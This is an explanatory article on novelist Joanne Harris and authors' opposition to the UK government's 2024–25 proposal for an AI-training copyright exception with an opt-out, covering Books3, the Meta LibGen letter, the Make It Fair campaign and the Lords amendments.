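# Joanne Harris and the UK government's 2024–25 proposal for an AI copyright opt-out

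## Joanne Harris and the use of books to train AI before December 2024

In December 2024 the UK government consulted the public on how copyright law should treat artificial intelligence. It favoured letting AI developers copy books, music and pictures to build their systems unless the owners had opted out, but dropped that preference in March 2026 in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The dispute was about generative AI, software that learns patterns from very large collections of existing work and then produces text, images or sound. The novelist Joanne Harris was one of many authors who had begun to object well before the consultation.

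Harris comes from Barnsley in Yorkshire and worked as a teacher for fifteen years. Her novel *Chocolat* (1999) became an Oscar-nominated film. According to her website, she has written more than 20 novels since, and her books are sold in over 50 countries. From 2018 to 2024 she sat on the board of the UK's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for authors. From 2020 to January 2024 she also chaired the management committee of the Society of Authors, the UK trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators.

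Much of what the Society did about AI came after Harris stepped down as chair, and its letter of March 2025 names a different chair. In *Leaving the Chair…*, Harris gave 18 January as her last day. The Bookseller reported in *Fox O'Loughlin elected new SoA chair succeeding Harris* (2024) that the committee had unanimously chosen the crime writer Vanessa Fox O'Loughlin to succeed her. While Harris was chair, twelve elected members and the heads of several specialist groups set the Society's policy together. Harris wrote in her farewell that the chair has no power to decide alone, though she did list "the ethical use of AI" among the Society's concerns.

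### How a book becomes training data

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers using copied works until it can predict, and so produce, similar material. The UK government described the usual steps for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A developer first gathers billions of items of text, much of it by automated crawling of the web and some from ready-made datasets. The developer then removes duplicates and poor material. Software then breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a number that the model can process.

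In pre-training, the stage that needs the most data and computing power, the model receives part of a passage and predicts what is missing. For example, it might receive the first nine words of a sentence in a novel and predict the tenth. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers on the connections in its network) to make the correct word more likely next time, and repeats this across the whole collection. A single book changes the weights very little. The developer later fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of material for a particular job, such as answering users' questions.

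Whether the finished model still contains the books is disputed. Google told the government that generative models are not databases but networks that store "learned relationships" between tokens. The Publishers Association, the trade body for UK publishers, pointed to evidence of a model reproducing text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. A claim of infringement does not depend on resolving this dispute, because the developer copies the book when downloading it, may well copy it again while cleaning and converting it, and may do so once more during training. Under UK law, these can count as copies in any storage medium, provided the author's expression survives. Unlike a human reader, who can learn from a novel without copying it, a developer has to copy the book first, and copyright applies at that point.

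### UK law and the exception of 2022

Under section 16 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, only the owner of a work may copy it or authorise others to do so, unless a copyright exception allows a particular use without the owner's consent. The UK government noted that AI developers have cited two of these exceptions. Section 28A covers certain temporary copies, and section 29A, in force since 2014, covers text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which normally requires copying it.

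Section 29A is narrow. The person making the copy must have lawful access to the work, must make the copy for computational analysis "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose", and must acknowledge the source where practical. Anyone who passes the copy on or uses it for something else without the owner's authority infringes copyright. A publisher cannot use a contract to forbid copying that meets these conditions. But a company training a commercial chatbot on novels would not meet the non-commercial condition, and if the novels were pirated, it would not have lawful access either.

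This protection did not extend to copying done abroad. Copyright law applies country by country, and the large AI firms told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. There they rely on fair use, a defence that American courts assess case by case. A British novelist with strong rights at home could therefore still need an American court to rule on the copying done to train these models. The first UK judgment on AI training, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, came after the period covered here and did little to change this. The court accepted that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy in the UK, but only if it contained copies of the works, and it found no evidence that Stability's image model did. That ruling was under appeal in March 2026.

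Ministers had already tried once to widen the TDM exception. On 28 June 2022 the government announced in *Artificial Intelligence and IP* that anyone with lawful access to a work should be able to mine it without further permission. SCL explained in *UK government issues response to consultation about AI and IP* that the exception would cover any purpose, including commercial ones, and that owners could not opt out or contract out of it. Owners could still charge for access to a work, but could not charge extra for the right to mine it. The government hoped to make the UK "a location of choice for data mining and AI development".

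The government dropped the plan after seven months. In January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged it to pause the plan immediately, according to Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining*. On 1 February the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals". He blamed poor consultation and political turmoil, and said the proposals had come out after he left the government. That appears to conflict with the press release of 28 June 2022, which quotes him, as minister, praising them.

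The debate that day covered much of what was argued later. Freeman said that officials had looked at the EU, the US, Japan and Singapore and found that all of them allowed more mining than the UK. The MP Damian Collins replied that none of those countries had gone as far as the British plan, and that Singapore, the closest, had no creative economy on the same scale. Freeman accepted that the rules should fit the economy they regulate, but he still defended part of the case for reform, saying that researchers in the life and social sciences often could not find out whom to ask about material on the internet. He also said that creators "need the ability to just opt out", and that those willing to license their work should get fair pay.

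In a written answer of 2 May 2023, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2023), Freeman confirmed that the broad exception was not going ahead and promised a code of practice by the summer. Section 29A stayed as it was. The 2022 plan had no opt-out, but the government included one in its "option 3" in December 2024. The law firm DLA Piper, in *TDM and training AI models*, saw this option as a middle ground.

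### Books3

Until August 2023, authors had mostly been arguing about copying they could not see. That month, *Revealed* (2023), an article in The Atlantic by the writer and programmer Alex Reisner, reported on the books in one training dataset. Reisner had downloaded the Pile, a huge collection of training text assembled by the AI research group EleutherAI, and extracted a part labelled Books3. Each line held the complete text of a book, without its title or author. Reisner searched the lines for ISBNs, the standard identifying numbers for books, and looked them up in a database. This identified more than 170,000 of roughly 190,000 entries, about a third of them fiction.

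Books3 came from Bibliotik, a shadow library, or online collection of pirated books. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, downloaded a copy of Bibliotik and converted its ebooks into plain text. Presser told Reisner that he sympathised with authors but feared a monopoly more, because without Books3 "only OpenAI can do what they're doing". Large companies also used the dataset. Meta trained its language model LLaMA on it, and Bloomberg used it for a model of its own but said it would leave Books3 out of future versions.

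In September The Atlantic published *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech* with a search tool that let anyone look up an author among the 183,000 titles for which Reisner had author information. Harris, then still chair of the Society, wrote on Twitter, "Eighteen of my books are on this database," and added that they had already been used to train AI without her consent. The novelist Damian Barr (2023) quoted the tweet in *My novel was stolen by a robot*, published in The Independent on 27 September.

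Her complaint was about consent, and the evidence supports it. Anyone could check the listing, although Reisner warned that his totals included reissues with separate ISBNs, so the number of distinct titles might be slightly lower. Meta and Bloomberg had both cited Books3 in their own research papers, so its use in training is well documented. Barr also connected the dataset with ChatGPT, which Reisner had not shown. OpenAI had disclosed only that it used two collections called Books1 and Books2, and outsiders did not know what was in the second.

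The legality of training AI on copied books was disputed in the United States. Meta's lawyers argued in a lawsuit there that neither LLaMA nor its output was "substantially similar" to the authors' books. Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, told The Atlantic that the industry's fair-use argument was strong, while Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard called the law "unsettled" when the copies came from an unauthorised source. In Britain, section 29A would not have covered the same copying if a company had done it for a commercial model.

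### The Society of Authors, 2023–24

In June 2023, a few months before the Books3 list appeared, the Society issued guidance on how authors could protect themselves from AI, saying that the new systems were "already having a direct impact on SoA members", according to The Bookseller's *SoA urges vigilance in new AI guidance for authors*. The guidance covered the use of AI by both authors and their publishers. A month later the Society welcomed a class action against OpenAI by the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad, as Books+Publishing reported in *UK Society of Authors welcomes legal action against OpenAI* (2023). Harris chaired the committee that set the Society's strategy during this period and tweeted about Books3 on her own initiative, but the chief executive, Nicola Solomon, spoke for the Society on the lawsuit.

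Harris's last weeks in the chair overlapped with a survey that the Society ran throughout January 2024. *SoA Survey UK* (2024), from the European Writers' Council, reports that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and that 65% of fiction writers expected it to reduce their future income. The Bookseller, in *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*, put the number of respondents at 787. The Society had about 12,500 members and also invited other authors, so only a small minority replied, and people who had lost work may have been keener to do so. The figures also concern competition from finished systems and reveal little about what authors thought of training itself. Some translators found the tools useful, with 37% saying that AI had supported their work.

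ALCS, on whose board Harris had served, asked its members about training directly in a much larger survey. Publishers Weekly, in *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, reported that 77% of the 13,574 members who took part did not know whether their work had been used to train AI. Of those who knew it had, only 7% had given permission. Most did not oppose training outright, whereas Barr had written that he would have refused if anyone had asked. About 91% wanted developers to ask first, 96% wanted fair payment, and about 81% said they would welcome a collective licence, under which one body grants permission for many authors at once.

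By then the Society, under Fox O'Loughlin, had moved from giving advice to giving formal notice. On 2 May 2024, 1,929 members voted on three resolutions at an extraordinary general meeting, according to The Indiependent's *SOA Takes Stand*. Members backed the resolution on AI, which declared that they did not consent to developers using their work. In August the Society acted on it by writing to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Apple, Meta and other technology companies. The Bookseller reported that the companies had seven days to acknowledge the letter and 21 to give a substantive reply, and that the Society wanted them to identify the works they had used, remove any they had used without permission, and create a way to request permission and pay for it.

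The Society told the companies in its letter that unlicensed training was "plainly against UK law". That was a reasonable reading of the 1988 Act for copying done inside the UK by a commercial developer. But the letter went mostly to American firms, and American law would govern copying done in California. Still, a company that had received the letter could hardly claim to think that the Society's members had no objection.

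Some publishers were already selling access to their authors' work. The Bookseller reported that Informa, the parent company of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, expected to earn $75 million from AI firms, and that its rival Wiley had received $23 million from a single unnamed buyer. Academics had protested against the Taylor & Francis sale. These deals showed that developers would pay for text, but a licence from the publisher did not guarantee that anyone had asked the author. In August 2024 the Creators' Rights Alliance, a coalition that includes the Society, sent its own letter asking developers to make sure that the creators themselves had given specific consent, and to accept that some would refuse on ethical grounds whatever the price.

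## The December 2024 proposal and the case against the opt-out

The government opened its consultation on 17 December 2024 and gave the public ten weeks to reply. In the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ministers set out three aims. Rights holders should control how AI developers use their work and be able to charge for it. Developers should have easy, lawful access to large amounts of good material, and they should disclose more about what they trained on. Ministers then described four options:

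- Option 0 would leave the law as it was.
- Option 1 would require a licence for all training on copyright works in the UK, and would stop firms that sell services in Britain from avoiding the rule by training abroad.
- Option 2 would allow data mining for any purpose with few or no restrictions, much like the plan that the previous government had dropped in 2023.
- Option 3 would allow data mining for any purpose unless the rights holder had said no, and would require developers to be open about their sources.

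Ministers called option 3 "the primary object of this consultation". They argued that the existing law was failing both sides, because authors could not enforce their rights or get paid and developers could not tell what was legal. They also said that court cases would take years to settle the matter, if they settled it at all, and that small British firms that could not afford to train abroad, as the leading developers did, were at a disadvantage.

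Option 1 would have given authors most of what they wanted. Ministers thought it would make Britain much less competitive than the EU and the US and might keep some of the most capable models out of Britain. They also doubted it would produce many more licences, since developers could train elsewhere. They rejected option 2 because it would leave rights holders with no control and might conflict with Britain's treaty obligations.

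The competition argument was incomplete, because an opt-out would bring Britain level with the EU but still give American developers relying on fair use little reason to move. The trade body techUK said some of its members saw option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" to stay competitive. By March 2026 the UK government accepted that an opt-out might not decide where many AI firms trained, and that small firms were the most likely to rely on it. Ministers were also weighing sectors of very different sizes. They valued the creative industries at £124.8 billion a year, while *AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries*, a University of Cambridge policy brief (Glenster, Hampton and colleagues, 2025), put the contribution of the UK's AI companies at £3.7 billion. The second figure excludes businesses that only use AI, where much of the hoped-for growth would come from.

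### The conditions on option 3

The exception would apply only to works the developer could lawfully access, such as public web pages or articles behind a subscription it had paid for. Many rights holders took this to exclude pirated books, though some other respondents found the term "lawful access" ambiguous.

Rights holders would also need an effective way to refuse. For works online, the refusal would have to be machine-readable, meaning that software could detect and act on it. A developer who copied a work without a licence after a valid refusal would infringe copyright. If a work had several rights holders, a refusal by any one of them would be enough.

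The third condition was transparency. The government suggested that developers might have to name the works and datasets they used, identify their web crawlers (the programs that collect pages automatically) and keep records showing that they had respected refusals. It also wanted to protect trade secrets and avoid overloading small firms, so it left open how much detail developers would have to give. It said it would not introduce the exception without transparency measures, and that the package could take effect once workable technology was in place. The main parts of the system therefore did not yet exist when ministers asked for views on it.

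### The European model

Option 3 closely resembled Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. The law firm Lewis Silkin explained that the directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers scientific research, and Article 4 covers commercial mining, provided that access is lawful and the rights holder has not reserved the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". A court in Hamburg has applied Article 4 to copying done to assemble a training dataset.

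Lewis Silkin pointed out that a British opt-out might add little work for publishers who had already opted out in the EU. That is a fair point for large publishers, if Britain accepts the same signals. But the government admitted that practice in the EU was inconsistent, and that nobody could say how far Article 4 had increased licensing. *Crunch Time for UK Copyright*, published by the European policy think tank CEPA, quoted Marcel Mir of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said that the EU had no clear definition of "machine-readable" and required too little transparency. The European Parliament has since called for a rethink of how EU copyright law applies to AI. However, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported the view that most large rights holders in the EU already offer licences designed for AI training. So Article 4 has not prevented a licensing market, at least for companies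 big enough to run a scheme.

### Could a novelist opt out?

Harris seems not to have commented on the opt-out in her own words during those ten weeks. The objections came from other writers and their organisations. The novelist Kate Mosse said that it "will not work" in The Bookseller's *Kate Mosse criticises new government proposal on AI*. In The Bookseller's *Kazuo Ishiguro urges government to reconsider AI opt-out plan*, Ishiguro said that "no one believes" it would work and that technology companies' lobbyists favoured it for that reason.

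The most widely used opt-out tool, robots.txt, gives novelists little protection because it covers only the website it sits on, and their books are mostly elsewhere. It is a small text file in a site's top-level directory that lists the pages crawlers should stay away from, and crawlers that follow the convention read it first. Google told the UK government that site owners understand robots.txt and use it successfully. By the time of the consultation, more than half of news publishers, whose articles appear on their own websites, were using it to block the main AI crawlers. A novelist with a personal website can also name those crawlers in the file, or tick a box on some hosting platforms, but this protects only what is on the site, such as blog posts or a sample chapter.

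The file also applies only to a site or a section of a site, so it does not cover copies of a story at other addresses. The government acknowledged that rights holders could not use it to allow one use, such as indexing by a search engine, while refusing generative AI. Compliance is voluntary, though option 3 would have given a refusal legal force. The News Media Association alleged that some AI developers disguise their crawlers as human readers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has been working on a version that would let site owners block whole categories of use. By March 2026 its working group had not agreed on how to treat AI assistants that look up web pages to answer a question.

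For the books themselves, whoever controls the rights would decide whether to reserve them, and the government accepted that this would often be a publisher rather than the novelist. A publisher can put a machine-readable refusal inside an ebook file, using a standard called TDMRep. Holloway, in *Bookwire Offers New Tools to Help Authors*, reported that the distributor Bookwire had also begun attaching such metadata for authors. The refusal stays in the file unless someone removes it, but ebooks sold years ago would not contain it. Many novels now carry a printed notice forbidding AI training, but *Don't train your model on my novel*, a paper from the University of Waterloo in Canada, concluded that these notices probably lack legal force. The notices would also have had trouble meeting the British test, since software would have to recognise an ordinary sentence as a refusal.

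Authors cannot attach an opt-out to pirated copies of their books. In March 2025 The Atlantic published a searchable list of Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library that Meta had used. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors condemns appalling use of pirated books in AI training* put LibGen's size at more than 7.5 million books. This is weaker evidence against option 3 than it seems, because if the requirement of lawful access excluded piracy, as rights holders believed, copying from LibGen in Britain would be illegal whether or not the author had opted out. Authors would find it hard to discover the copying and sue, but that is just as hard under existing law.

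An opt-out also would not undo past training. Glenster and colleagues noted that nobody had explained how to identify or erase works already in the datasets, or how to compensate their owners. If developers had already copied a writer's backlist, opting out would mainly affect future models.

In a May 2025 op-ed in the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, a writer complained of having to opt out 216 titles, one for each edition of each book. The writer was almost certainly the British novelist Adam Nevill, whose blog post *AI, an author's thoughts after the Atlantic magazine broke the Meta heist* tells the same story in nearly the same words. The op-ed is about the UK plan and calls it a "bill", but option 3 was a proposal in a consultation, and the government had not drafted a law to carry it out. The 216 entries were for an account with a private licensing company, Created by Humans. The government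 had not proposed that authors register every ISBN, and had suggested that a refusal attached to one copy might cover other copies of the same work. The figure is good evidence of how tedious a badly designed system would be, but it does not show what option 3 would have required.

Much of the dispute over workability is about whether a refusal applies to a copy or to a work. Rights holders wanted it to apply to the work, so that a single refusal would bind every developer wherever the text appeared. Developers preferred signals tied to a web address, which they could check once, when they collected the data. OpenAI warned that later refusals would require a legal review before each training run, with "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". That would be a real burden, but the system developers preferred would do very little for a novelist, for the reasons above.

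A central registry could give authors what they wanted. The author, or someone acting for the author, would list each work once, and developers would remove it from their datasets however they had obtained it. The company Spawning already ran one, the Do Not Train registry. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* reported that it had more than 1.5 billion entries and that the developers of several new models, including Stable Diffusion, had respected it. The article also described Do Not Track, a 2009 standard for refusing online tracking that advertisers never widely adopted because they had no incentive to. A legal duty to respect the registry would give AI developers that incentive. The European Commission has ordered a feasibility study of a registry for the EU.

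Developers would also have to recognise a listed book within a large body of text. This looks achievable, since Reisner had identified most of Books3 by ISBN. Short extracts and files without an ISBN would be harder to identify. In music, the makers of one audio model had used recognition software to remove copyright recordings before training.

So Mosse was right about the tools that existed in December 2024, but Ishiguro's "no one" was too strong. Several large developers told the government that opting out could be made easy, and opposed option 3 because they feared so many owners would opt out that the exception would be worth little. The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting Copyright* took the opt-out as the starting point for its own plan, while acknowledging doubts about the technology. *AI and copyright in the UK*, a post on the law blog TechnoLlama, also argued for a wider exception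 with a robust opt-out.

The independent research gives more support to the critics. CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025), a submission from the copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, concluded that an opt-out would be hard to implement, would raise costs and would make it harder for new firms to enter the market. The last point matters because ministers had presented option 3 as helping small developers. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, also said that many of them worried about the cost of complying.

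### Was it fair?

Even a perfect registry would not answer the objection that an opt-out reverses the principle of copyright. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a book, and anyone who wants to copy it has to ask. Under option 3, silence would count as permission. The trade body UK Music said that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". *Turning Copyright on Its Head* (2025), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, makes the same objection in its title.

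Nicola Solomon, the former chief executive of the Society of Authors, argued in The Bookseller's *Creators' Rights Alliance chair says UK government has been beguiled* that the proposal went against the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The treaty forbids its members to make copyright protection depend on formalities such as registration, and having to opt out looks rather like one. The argument is serious but unsettled. EU countries also belong to the convention and adopted Article 4 anyway, and the British government promised to keep within its treaty obligations.

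Some defenders of an exception thought that training should not need consent. *Permission to Learn*, a report by the think tank Onward, argued that training analyses works without reproducing or replacing them, and so does not do the harm that copyright exists to prevent. But developers do copy works to train their models, and the claim about replacement is also doubtful. The UK government acknowledged in 2026 that the output of AI models may compete with the creators whose work they learned from.

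Ministers also argued that option 3 would give authors more control. Authors already had the right to refuse, they said, but could rarely use it because they could not see who was copying their books. Under option 3, they would get disclosure and a standard way to refuse. Richard Combes of ALCS agreed that transparency would be "the foundation for licences", but called the exception premature. Transparency and better tools would also help authors under existing law, however, and the government could introduce both without an exception. Under its proposal, authors would have to accept the exception in return for these measures, and the exception would mainly benefit developers.

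The burden would also have fallen unevenly. Mosse said that policing the use of their work would leave writers with less time to write. Many individuals sent the government a template reply in which they argued that small creators were the least likely to reserve their rights and the most exposed to competition from AI. The Creators' Rights Alliance called opting out "significantly burdensome" for individuals and, for large numbers of works, "impossible". Glenster and colleagues expected newer and less established artists to suffer most, since they may lack the skills and money to send notices. They gave reasons for this but no measurements, and nobody had tested a British opt-out on working authors.

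One answer was to let organisations opt out on behalf of their members, which would have let ALCS or a similar body handle the paperwork for thousands of novelists. The government said collecting societies would need to be able to do this effectively, but admitted that reserving a whole catalogue was still difficult. Publishers Weekly reported that 72% of members in the ALCS survey wanted to keep a right to opt out within a collective licence, so authors did not object to opt-outs as such. Under a collective licence, authors would be paid unless they withdrew, on terms set by a body they belonged to, whereas under option 3 authors who did not opt out would not be paid.

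Solomon favoured licensing, provided authors entered into it freely, and came close to describing an opt-out she might accept. Before anyone could consider one, she said, authors would need fair payment, the return of unused rights, proper enforcement, and information about how their work was used and what it earned. They would also need a "touch once only" system, so that they never had to repeat a refusal.

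The last objection was about bargaining power. Rights holders warned that those who wanted to sell licences would be "competing with free" if developers could take enough unreserved work for nothing. The Society of Authors told the government that the consultation was already creating uncertainty and harming the market. Ishiguro asked why Britain should change its law to benefit "mammoth corporations" at the expense of individual artists. The Startup Coalition replied that developers would train on British work whatever Parliament did, and that Britain would only lose the economic benefit. That may well be true of companies that train in the United States, but it is also a reason to doubt that changing British law would achieve much either way. Glenster said in the University of Cambridge's *Forcing UK creatives to 'opt out' of AI training* (2025) that "the business case has yet to be made"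 for an opt-out that would help the creative industries grow.

Requiring permission would not have given individual authors much bargaining power either. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that few existing deals benefited individual creators and that payments would be very small. CREATe found that creators' earnings had fallen dramatically over a decade and that money from AI licences did not reach authors transparently. Solomon wanted publishers to start by assuming that they did not own the AI rights, just as most older contracts had not given them ebook rights.

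CREATe's own plan dealt with payment and permission separately. It would keep opt-in as the default, but widen the research exception in section 29A to cover all research, commercial or not, until a product reached the market, when transparency and licensing duties would begin. Authors would also gain a legal right to a share of whatever their publishers earned from AI developers. The published version, *Copyright and AI in the UK* (Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues, 2025), called the government's approach "a missed opportunity". CREATe acknowledged a difficulty with its plan: people can now train models on their own computers, where infringement is hard to detect before a product goes on sale. But the plan would give authors a claim on money that publishers were already receiving. The government's consultation offered no such right, and asked only whether the government should support good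 licensing practice.

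## Make It Fair and the authors' protests of 2025

On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, most of Britain's daily newspapers came wrapped in the same advertisement. It warned that the government wanted to change the law "to favour big tech platforms", which could then train AI on British creative work without permission or payment. The News Media Association (NMA), the trade body for news publishers, organised the campaign, according to the Morning Star, and called it Make It Fair. Printweek's *'Tech giants should not profit from stolen content'* listed trade bodies for magazines and recorded music among its backers.

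Maher (2025) found in *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition to AI* that the Financial Times and the Racing Post were among the few papers to keep their own front pages. The Independent, which has no print edition, ran the campaign's material on its home page. Local weeklies ran the same material over the following week.

A QR code on the cover linked to a page where readers could write to their MP. The campaign asked fairly little of ministers. In the launch statement, published in ALPSP's *Make it Fair* (2025), the NMA's chief executive, Owen Meredith, asked them to affirm that existing copyright law applied to AI and to require developers to disclose what material they used. Neither request would have given creators a new right to payment.

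The statement also put the creative industries' contribution to the economy at over £120 billion a year and predicted a "devastating" effect on them. The figure is close to the government's own, but it covers the whole sector, and nobody had a good estimate of how much of that income an exception would have put at risk. Mosse (2025) complained in *Kate Mosse's diary* that ministers, when pressed, admitted they had not commissioned a study of the likely losses.

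The newspapers were also campaigning for their own income, since they hoped to sell licences to AI firms. The editorials that Maher collected all supported the campaign. The News Media Association's *Make It Fair* reports that 11.2 million people saw the campaign on its first day, and that 69% of respondents to a OnePoll survey supported its aim, which the association describes as preventing legal changes that would let AI firms use work "without permission or payment". It is hard to know how many would have agreed if they had also been told that copyright owners could opt out.

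Musicians protested on the same day with *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. More than 1,000 of them, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, put their names to it. The twelve track titles spell out a demand that the government not "legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer and former AI executive, launched the album.

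### Harris and the open letters

Harris is not among the 34 people who signed a letter to The Times that day, though the film producer Pippa Harris is. The Beatles Bible's *Paul McCartney co-signs letter demanding creative copyright against AI* (2025) lists all of them, including Kazuo Ishiguro, Michael Morpurgo and Jeanette Winterson. The signatories called the government's plan a "wholesale giveaway" to Silicon Valley and urged ministers to accept amendments that the House of Lords had made to a data bill.

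Two days earlier, The Observer had published a letter from more than 2,000 people, most prominently children's authors and illustrators. againstthebox's *Open letter* (2025) names the illustrator Simona Ciraolo as the letter's writer and lists six people who initiated it, including Anna Ganley, chief executive of the Society of Authors, but not Harris. The Guardian's *Don't Gift Our Work to AI Billionaires* (2025) names only a few of the signatories, and Harris is not among them.

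Her position on an earlier and much larger statement is also uncertain. In October 2024 Newton-Rex organised a one-sentence declaration that unlicensed training was a "major, unjust threat" to creators' livelihoods. The British Copyright Council put the number of signatories at over 31,000. In *British stars join generative AI protest against 'unlicensed use' of works*, Iorizzo (2024) named Ishiguro, Ian Rankin and Malorie Blackman but not Harris. With so many signatories, her omission from the article is weak evidence that she did not sign.

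More than 400 people and organisations signed a letter to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in May 2025, but Joanne Harris is not on the list of signatories in ACID's *Creative titans and industry leaders urge the Prime Minister*, which includes three other people called Harris. Ganley and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society did sign, but their signatures committed their organisations, not Harris, who is a former chair of Ganley's organisation and a former director of the society. Harris is also not among the creatives listed on another letter to Starmer that September, published by the AOP (2025), an association of online publishers.

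Harris did sign the Society's letter about Meta in March 2025, and she spoke to The Independent about AI in May.

### The letter about Meta and LibGen

The letter grew out of an American lawsuit in which the comedian Sarah Silverman, the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and others accused Meta of training its Llama models on pirated books. Locus (2025) quoted a memo from the case recording that Meta's AI team had approval to use the shadow library LibGen after "escalation to MZ" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive). The memo also warned that press coverage of a dataset "we know to be pirated" could weaken Meta's position with regulators. Meta had considered paying for licences, but the court documents describe the process as "incredibly slow" and "unreasonably expensive".

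The Atlantic reported on these documents on 20 March, when it published its LibGen search tool. A week later, the Society of Authors posted an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, on the petition site Change.org. *Protect authors' livelihoods from the unlicensed use of their work in AI training* alleged that people "at the very highest level at Meta" had decided to download and use LibGen, which held millions of books and 81 million research papers. The letter called this "a clear infringement of copyright law" and said that authors could not realistically sue a company with so much money.

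The Society wanted Nandy to summon senior Meta executives to Parliament to answer the allegations in detail, promise to respect authors' copyright in future, and agree to pay for all past infringement. It also asked the government to take "all action available" to protect authors. Harris signed the letter as an individual, alongside Richard Osman, Val McDermid, Sarah Waters, Ishiguro and Mosse. Ganley and Vanessa Fox O'Loughlin signed for the Society.

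An early report, BOOM's *UK Authors Slam Meta for Copyright Violations, Demand Government Response*, put the number of signatures on the petition at nearly 5,000. In April the children's author Abie Longstaff wrote in *Why I – and other bestselling authors – are protesting outside Meta today* that more than 12,000 authors had signed, but the petition was open to anyone, and at least one supporter who left a comment had not yet published a book. The Society led the demonstration Longstaff was writing about, outside Meta's London office, where one placard read "Get the Zuck off our books", according to The Bookseller's *Let's not Zuck up, the existential struggle is on*. Longstaff mentioned Harris as a signatory, not as a protester.

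Meta mostly disputed the law rather than the facts. According to Newsio, it argued in court that downloading books from some parts of LibGen to train Llama 3 was fair use, and that the model does not "replicate" the authors' works. So there was good evidence that Meta had used LibGen. An author who found a novel in the search tool knew that LibGen held a copy, but could not be sure that Meta had trained on it.

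The letter's argument about Britain was weaker. It said there was "no question" that scraping books to train generative AI was unlawful in the UK, but it did not claim that Meta had done the copying there, where British law would apply. It was also odd to ask Nandy for a summons, since committees of MPs or peers, not ministers, call witnesses to Parliament.

American judges have since accepted in some cases that training can be fair use. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Judge William Alsup had agreed that the AI company Anthropic could train its model Claude on copyrighted books. But Anthropic paid authors $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle the case, which also concerned its use of pirated copies. Meta was still relying on fair use in May 2026, when it promised to fight a new lawsuit "aggressively".

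The letter Harris signed is about copying that Meta had allegedly already done, and it does not mention the opt-out or the consultation. Neither a future right to refuse nor dropping the proposal would have reversed that copying or compensated authors for it. The signatories wanted compensation and enforcement of the existing law. Longstaff made the connection with the opt-out, arguing that it would leave authors to discover unlicensed use and object afterwards. Harris may well have agreed, but her signature shows only that she wanted the government to hold Meta to account.

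In the May interview with Coffey, *Author Joanne Harris on new Chocolat prequel*, Harris called AI an "existential threat" and said that it was already replacing illustrators, journalists and translators. She accused the government of "sucking up to tech bros" in the belief that AI would make everyone rich. "We don't want machines to dream for us," she said. Her complaint in 2023 had been about consent, but she was now also worried about competition and about readers losing contact with another person's experience.

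Harris also predicted that AI would increasingly feed on its own output until it produced only "garbage" and died, possibly after the creative industries had died. That has not happened so far, and the models have improved a great deal. Her point about jobs is better supported, since translators and illustrators had reported losses to the Society a year earlier. She did not discuss how an opt-out would work.

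### The Kidron amendments

The bill mentioned in the letter to The Times was the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which ministers had introduced in October 2024, two months before the consultation. It dealt with matters such as data-sharing schemes modelled on open banking. Fortune (2025) reported that the government wanted to use the bill to create the copyright exception, but the bill never contained it. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords with no party, saw the bill as a chance to strengthen copyright while the consultation was still going on.

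Her original amendments would have made AI companies follow UK copyright law wherever they were based. They were the boldest version because they were meant to cover training done abroad, which British law otherwise misses. On 28 January 2025 the Lords voted 145 to 126 for one part of the package, which would have required the Information Commissioner, the data regulator, to report on how well it enforced the new rules. The result is in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

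The government, which has a large majority in the House of Commons, removed the amendments there in March. According to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*, the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins tried to restore them in early May and lost by 287 votes to 88. The bill then began to pass back and forth between the two Houses, a process known as ping-pong that continues until they agree on the text.

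Kidron now concentrated on transparency. Her next amendment would have required AI firms to tell copyright owners which of their works they had used, so that owners could enforce their rights. She organised the May letter to Starmer, which was timed to support the amendment. The Lords passed the amendment on 12 May by 272 votes to 125.

Ministers did not want to legislate "piecemeal" before they had finished considering the consultation. They offered to assess the economic impact of their options and to report on transparency and on whether an opt-out was feasible. In an open letter published by The Entrepreneurs Network (2025) on the day of the vote, AI founders, investors and academics asked the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to have the amendments rejected, which they said would undermine a careful consultation process. The Conservative peer Lord Black replied that on the government's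 timetable no transparency rules would arrive until the very end of the Parliament.

The government had some reason to wait. A duty to list every work would have been a large part of any final settlement, and ministers had asked the public how detailed it should be. But the delay favoured developers, who could go on training without telling anyone what they used.

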